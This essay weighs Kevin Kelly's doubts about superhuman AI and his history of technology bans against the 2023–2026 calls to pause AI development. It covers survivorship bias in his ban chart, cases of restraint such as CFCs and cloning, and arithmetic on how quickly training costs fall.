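Kelly points out that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity have limits, infers that intelligence has one too, and asks why people could not already be at it. But a limit can be far above human ability. The speed of light is more than twenty million times the top speed of the fastest sprinter. Kelly's own examples of calculators and search engines show that people are far below the maximum in arithmetic and memory. Alexander accepts that AI progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling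 argument for placing the limit at any particular point, including just below human level.

Kelly wrote in 2017 that there was "zero evidence" that AI's intelligence was doubling at regular intervals by any measure, and that only the inputs were growing exponentially. He asked Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasting exponential progress, about this. Kurzweil replied that AI improves by levels, and that each added level takes exponentially more computation and algorithmic complexity. Kelly called this almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion.

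Steady progress is also enough to produce superhuman AI. If each level takes ten times as much computing as the last, and the available computing grows tenfold every three years, AI gains a level every three years. It eventually surpasses people if human intelligence is a finite number of levels above it and computing keeps growing. Kurzweil himself still expected AI to match the human neocortex by 2029. Kelly's point about exponential growth is therefore much more relevant to how suddenly superhuman AI would arrive than to whether it would arrive.

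Some measures of AI have since grown exponentially. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that the length of software tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a given level of performance fell by 47% a quarter over three years, which means it halved every 3.3 months. Kelly's own figure for the halving time, from October 2026, is six to seven months.

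A falling price doesn't mean that the best models are getting twice as smart, and whether they are depends on the unit of measurement. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the top score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Researchers often build such indices so that each extra point multiplies a model's odds of passing a given test (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a fixed factor. On an index of that kind, a steady rise in points means exponential growth in the odds. Kelly could still argue that nobody has found the right unit, but he couldn't defend the claim that no measure shows exponential growth.

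### Thinkism

Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He says no AI could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because biologists don't yet have the right data. Getting that data takes experiments, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to get new data.

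Kelly thinks simulations only partly help. They run faster than the real processes they model because they leave something out, and someone then has to check them against those processes, which run at their own pace. He grants that AI will significantly speed up discovery, but says there will be no instant discoveries in the minute, hour, day or year that a smarter-than-human AI appears.

Mathematics is the clearest exception, because thought and computation can be enough to produce a proof without a laboratory. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents found the Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours.

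Biology fits Kelly's account much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes how general-purpose models designed new proteins meant to bind to chosen targets. Specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. The researchers still needed laboratory tests to find out which designs worked. Only about 11% bound to their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026).

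Still, an 11% success rate can save a lot of time. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of ten would contain at least one success 69% of the time, and a batch of forty 99% of the time. A laboratory can test forty designs at once. Better thinking can therefore reduce the number of rounds of experiment, though not the length of each. Binding is only an early step towards a drug, and trials in patients would still take years.

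Kelly extends the argument to AI research. Believers in an intelligence explosion expect a smarter-than-human AI to design a smarter one, and so on, and he replies that inventing new minds also takes data and trial and error. These experiments run on computers, so they don't have to wait for cells, but the large ones are expensive. Kelly (2026), in *Without a theory of intelligence*, points out that developers may learn only after a $100 million training run whether their approach was any good. This is a reason to expect the process to be slower than thought alone, but not to think that AI will stop short of human ability, since a system could be better than every biologist and still have to wait for cells to grow.

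### What Kelly said in 2026

In 2017 Kelly stated flatly that "intelligence is not a single dimension". In the August 2026 essay, he says we don't know whether it has one dimension or many, what it is, how to measure it or how much energy it needs. He hopes that experiments on AI will lead to a theory of intelligence, which might reveal diminishing returns to scale or a limit on how smart anything can get. He also allows that there may be no such theory.

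Kelly doesn't say that he has changed his mind, and he ended the older essay by admitting that he could be wrong and that someone might discover a universal metric. But his new position weakens his earlier argument, because if nobody knows how many dimensions intelligence has, he cannot use their number to show that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, or to support his 2017 judgement that superhuman AI was highly unlikely.

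Ignorance doesn't show that superhuman AI is likely either, but the lack of a theory doesn't prevent people from building it. Kelly compares AI to the steam engine. Engineers built working steam engines and spent decades improving them inefficiently before they had a theory of heat.

Kelly took a different line in September 2026. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, reports a podcast conversation in which Kelly said that people can recognise a singularity, meaning a change that reorganises everything, only in retrospect. He said language was one, and that nobody noticed at the time. He therefore thinks the AI singularity will always seem about to happen, because every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before take-off. He also found it silly to expect AI to bring either heaven on earth or extinction, with nothing in between.

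Kelly is right that an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so no one can tell from the curve alone that a special moment has come. But people can recognise particular events when they happen, such as an AI outscoring the best human experts on a given test. The retrospective view also assumes that someone survives to look back, which people who fear extinction doubt. Kelly has never put that risk at zero. In 2017 he compared it to an asteroid strike, which he said was worth preparing for but should not govern policy on everything else. Whether doubts like his remove the need for a pause is a separate question.

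## Bans, delays and the argument over pausing AI, 2006 to 2026

Kelly's doubts about superhuman AI are relevant to whether anyone needs to pause AI development, but not to whether a pause could work. His main evidence on the second question is a survey of earlier bans, published on his blog. Its chart's file name suggests he made it in February 2006, four years before *What Technology Wants*.

### Forty bans in a thousand years

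For *The Futility of Prohibition*, published on The Technium, Kelly looked for every large-scale prohibition of the past 1,000 years. He counted official bans on a specific technology by a nation, culture or religious group, but not those by individuals or small localities. He found about 40, including bans on crossbows, blood transfusions, cars and computers.

Ming China banned ships for ocean exploration for three centuries, Italy banned silk reeling for 200 years, and Japan banned guns for one century according to Kelly, or about two according to Dafoe. Kelly says few other bans lasted as long, and that bans became shorter as technology changed faster. He argues that a technology banned in one country will thrive in another and eventually come back, so "prohibitions are in effect postponements".

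Kelly is less sure whether bans work while they last. France banned the manufacture of machine-made cotton fabric to protect rural households that made cloth by hand. Kelly accepts that such bans can succeed in the short term, though they often make the later transition worse.

The small number of bans shows that governments rarely try to ban a technology, not that their attempts fail. A ban that ended can still have succeeded. Kelly says prohibitions don't last much longer than accepted technologies take to become obsolete, but a ban that lasts that long has kept people from using the technology for most of its useful life, which may be all its supporters wanted.

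### The bans missing from the chart

Kelly's evidence that bans are getting shorter is a chart of how long each ban lasted against the year it began. He included only bans that had ended, which can produce a downward trend by itself. Suppose that in every era half of all bans last 10 years and half last 50. By 2006, all the bans that began in 1900 have ended, and their average length is 30 years. Of the bans that began in 1980, only the 10-year ones have ended, so the chart shows the average falling from 30 years to 10 even though bans last as long as they did before.

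The same thing happens with a more realistic spread of lengths. If every ban has the same chance of ending in any given year, and the true average is always 30 years, a chart made in 2006 would show this:

| Year the bans began | Average length of those that had ended | Share still in force, and so missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 26.8 years | 3% |
| 1950 | 19.8 years | 15% |
| 1980 | 11.1 years | 42% |
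| 2000 | 2.9 years | 82% |

Kelly doesn't discuss this problem. The usual remedy is to keep ongoing bans in the data and count each as lasting at least as long as it has so far. Modern bans may really be shorter, but his chart can't establish that they are.

### Technologies that people have held back

Kelly's definition also excludes much of what this debate calls restraint, which means deciding not to develop or use a technology that people could build, whether or not a law forbids it. Katja Grace, Matthijs Maas and Jeffrey Heninger, who study the future of AI, have collected cases of restraint. Matuschak's *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises Grace's complaint that the AI community has enormous ambitions for building AI but treats slowing down as impossible or not worth trying.

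American nuclear power is one of these cases. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but the share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. No national law banned reactors, but stricter regulation helped make them very expensive, and no company began building a new one between 1978 and 2013. Other countries did build them, so this is evidence about restraint in only one country.

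Maas points out that technologies nobody deployed are hard to study, so historians probably undercount decisions not to build them. The lists of simultaneous inventors similarly leave out devices that nobody invented. But people who collect cases of restraint also choose ones that fit their argument, and most of their global examples have lasted only about fifty years. These examples are therefore much better evidence about a pause of a few decades than about a permanent ban.

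Three prohibitions still in force show what makes restraint easier or harder. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and had cloned monkeys by 2018, so they could probably clone a human. Dozens of countries forbid reproductive cloning, although the United States has no federal ban. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. Few people want to have a child by cloning, because fertility clinics offer most infertile couples other ways to have children.

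The ban on biological weapons has a more mixed record. The treaty has been in force since 1975 and covers nearly every country, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme until the early 1990s. Even so, no government today admits to having biological weapons. Armies have also had little use for them, because they spread unpredictably and can infect the side that uses them.

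The ban on CFCs, the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer, is the most successful of the three. Every country has joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which has ended about 99% of the production of ozone-depleting chemicals. When some factories in eastern China apparently began making one of these gases again after 2012, scientists detected it in the air, and emissions fell within a few years. Manufacturers could give up CFCs because they had substitutes. Kelly allows in his survey that people might find a better replacement during a delay. He still says a technology "cannot be eliminated, only postponed", but CFCs have been close to elimination for well over a decade.

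| Technology | Profit from going ahead | Cost of going ahead | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small | Within reach of a good laboratory | Hard until someone announces a birth |
| Biological weapons | None commercially, and doubtful military value | Low for a government | Hard, because the same equipment makes vaccines |
| CFCs | Moderate, but substitutes exist | Low for a chemical company | Easy, by sampling the air |
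| The most capable AI | Potentially enormous | Billions of dollars at present | Easy for huge data centres, hard for small ones |

None of the three offered anything like the profit or military advantage that governments and companies expect from AI, which is the best reason to doubt that they are good precedents. Cost and detection are more favourable to a pause, at least for now, because AI computing centres are expensive and would be hard for a government to miss. In his October 2026 essay, Kelly describes centres with millions of chips that use gigawatts of power and cost tens of billions of dollars.

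### Steering by use, rules and invention

Kelly gave his fullest account of AI policy in an interview with Noahpinion, which Fortune (2023) covered on 9 March, about three weeks before the first well-known call for a pause. He described three ways of steering a technology. Users steer it by how they choose to use it, as when viewers' preference for watching on demand led to streaming. Governments steer it by regulation. Inventors steer it by solving the problems it causes, as when phone makers added vibration so phones didn't have to ring.

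Kelly thinks regulation is often necessary, but that early rules "tend to brake more than steer" because first impressions of a new technology are usually wrong. In Singularity Radio's *Techno-Optimism, Risk vs. Regulation, and China*, he criticises the precautionary principle, which he describes as allowing nothing until someone proves it harmless. He says that nobody holds existing technologies to that standard and that doing nothing also causes harm. He wants people to keep using a technology and checking its effects, and governments to regulate on evidence of actual rather than imagined harm.

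Kelly's main example of good regulation is DDT. Governments stopped farmers from spraying it over whole plantations, where it poisoned wildlife, but still allowed small amounts for killing malarial mosquitoes in villages. This example doesn't fit well with his view of bans, because the United States banned nearly all uses of DDT in 1972 and an international treaty now restricts it to disease control. His example of steering a technology is thus largely a ban with an exception, and it has lasted more than fifty years.

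He also makes an exception for war. In *Generative AI and life advice for the future with Kevin Kelly* (Peter, Riemer and Kelly), an interview recorded in spring 2023, he says he worries about the use of AI in cyberwar and wants treaties on what is allowed. He agrees when an interviewer compares them to the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons. He thinks the difficulty is verifying compliance, because aerial photographs can show tanks but not cyberweapons. A limit on very large data centres would be easier to verify.

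### The calls for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

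No leading laboratory stopped. Six months later, Albergotti (2023) wrote in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI. The voluntary appeal failed, but that isn't good evidence about what a law or treaty could do.

Other campaigners wanted much more than six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in TIME that the moratorium would be better than nothing but that he hadn't signed the letter because it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide shutdown of large training runs. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The prohibition would end once those conditions were met, so it is also a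 kind of pause, though possibly a very long one.

By 2026 campaigners were concentrating on treaties. MIRI (2026) says that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe, whoever built it. MIRI researchers had already published a draft agreement under which countries would limit the scale of training and track AI chips. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

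Kelly does not seem to have commented on the 2023 letter or the 2025 statement. Four weeks after the letter came out, he recorded an episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Kevin Kelly on Advice, Travel, and Tech* (2023), with the economist Tyler Cowen. They talked about AI art, whether an AI might ask for baptism, and how the Amish choose technology, but not about pausing or regulating AI. Anyone who uses Kelly's thesis to argue against a pause is drawing an inference that he does not seem to have drawn in public.

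### Inevitability as an argument against pausing

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, makes the argument explicitly in its 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*. It uses much of the same evidence as Kelly, including simultaneous inventions and the similar development of isolated civilisations. It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, much as Kelly compares technology to raindrops. But it reaches a much more specific conclusion than he does, that the full automation of the economy is inevitable and people can only choose whether to hurry it along. Kelly leaves the forms and uses of AI open, and we cannot tell from the invention of pottery or the telephone whether machines will do every job.

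The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lists Kelly among the "patron saints" of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), but his main argument against slowing AI doesn't depend on technology being inevitable. He says that any delay will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. That is a reason not to pause even if a pause would work, and it assumes that people can delay AI.

Critics often argue both that a pause would fail and that it would do harm. The libertarian magazine Reason said of the 2023 proposal that "It's a Bad Idea and Won't Work Anyway". Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) calls the October 2025 statement both futile and potentially dangerous. But a pause that had no effect couldn't delay any cures. The two claims are more consistent if a pause would work only partly, for example by stopping careful developers but not careless ones. Critics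 would then have to show who would carry on and how far they would get, which they can't do with a general claim about technology.

Some writers object to talk of inevitability. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology "prophets" for telling the public that a godlike AI is coming whatever happens and that only they can make it safe. Goldsmith, who writes a policy newsletter, notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Alex Karp of Palantir have huge financial stakes in their predictions, because belief in inevitability keeps investors and governments paying. Their financial interest is a good reason to check whether AI is inevitable, but it doesn't make the claim false.

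The belief that AI development is inevitable can also be self-fulfilling. Gilman reports that Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, cited competitive pressure to explain why people who are alarmed by AI keep building it. If each company continues only because it expects the others to, an agreement that changed those expectations could stop them all, provided they could check that the others were complying.

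### How much time could a pause buy?

Kelly acknowledges in his survey that people can postpone a technology, and he says the Amish find such a delay "useful enough". A pause is a postponement, so his thesis is a much stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a pause, especially one meant to give researchers time to make AI safer. The practical question is how long people could maintain a pause.

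Kelly's estimate that the cost of a given AI capability halves every six to seven months is relevant here, though he made it in an essay about personal AI, not about pauses. At seven months, the cost after *t* months is the original cost divided by 2^(*t*/7). Suppose a training run costs $10 billion today:

| Time from now | Fall in cost | Cost of the same run |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | $5.5 billion |
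| 1 year | 3.3-fold | $3.0 billion |
| 2 years | 11-fold | $930 million |
| 5 years | 380-fold | $26 million |
| 10 years | 145,000-fold | $69,000 |

To enforce a one-year pause, governments would have to watch a small number of companies. After ten years at this rate, they would have to watch every university department and many hobbyists. Kelly expects individuals to be able to train a model like today's best within about a decade. He looks forward to this, as he would much rather have a billion AIs running the world than three or four.

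But a pause would probably slow the fall in cost. Kelly's estimate combines two trends. Every eight months, better designs and training methods halve the computing needed for a given capability, and chips also get cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, the two trends together halve the cost every six months, making it about a million times lower after ten years. If a pause stopped all progress in designs and methods but did not affect chips, the cost would fall only 32-fold in ten years, and the $10 billion run would still cost about $310 million.

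The true figure would lie between these extremes. A halt to large training runs would deprive researchers of their most informative experiments and reduce the field's funding, but they could still test many ideas on small computers. MIRI's draft agreement would therefore restrict some research as well as training. Restricting research would make a long pause easier to sustain but much more intrusive, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find out what people are working on.

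On the same figures, even a complete one-year halt to progress in methods would delay the date at which a capability reaches any given price by only nine months, because chips would keep getting cheaper.

### Is a pause needed?

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, objects that "You can't ban something that doesn't exist". But governments have done so more than once. Many outlawed human cloning before anyone had cloned a person, and in 1995 they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. The objection makes more sense as a claim that a ban is unnecessary because superintelligence isn't coming soon, if at all.

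Kelly's doubts about superhuman AI support that claim, but not the claim that a pause would fail. If he is right that superhuman AI is unlikely, banning only that would sacrifice little, provided regulators could leave other AI alone. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book co-written by Yudkowsky, argues that people could keep using ChatGPT and other current tools under a ban on further development. But even if superhuman AI were impossible, halting all training of more capable models would lose whatever those models could have done, which may be a great deal in medicine and science.

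Kelly's preference for evidence from use is a more serious objection to an early pause. Learning from use has worked for many technologies because people survived the first failures. The Amish, for example, watch how a device affects their neighbours before adopting it. Kelly told Cowen that he might try a brain-computer interface if all his friends had used one "and they lived". But humanity can't watch anyone else try superhuman AI first. Yudkowsky argues that the important thresholds may not be obvious and that a laboratory could cross one without noticing, in which case the evidence might come too late to use.

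People who expect AI to fail in smaller ways first have more reason to wait, though waiting could still do harm. Gilman reports that the unnamed head of an AI company told computer scientist Stuart Russell that governments wouldn't act until there was a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". According to Russell, the executive considered such a disaster the best outcome available, because otherwise the companies would keep racing towards something worse.
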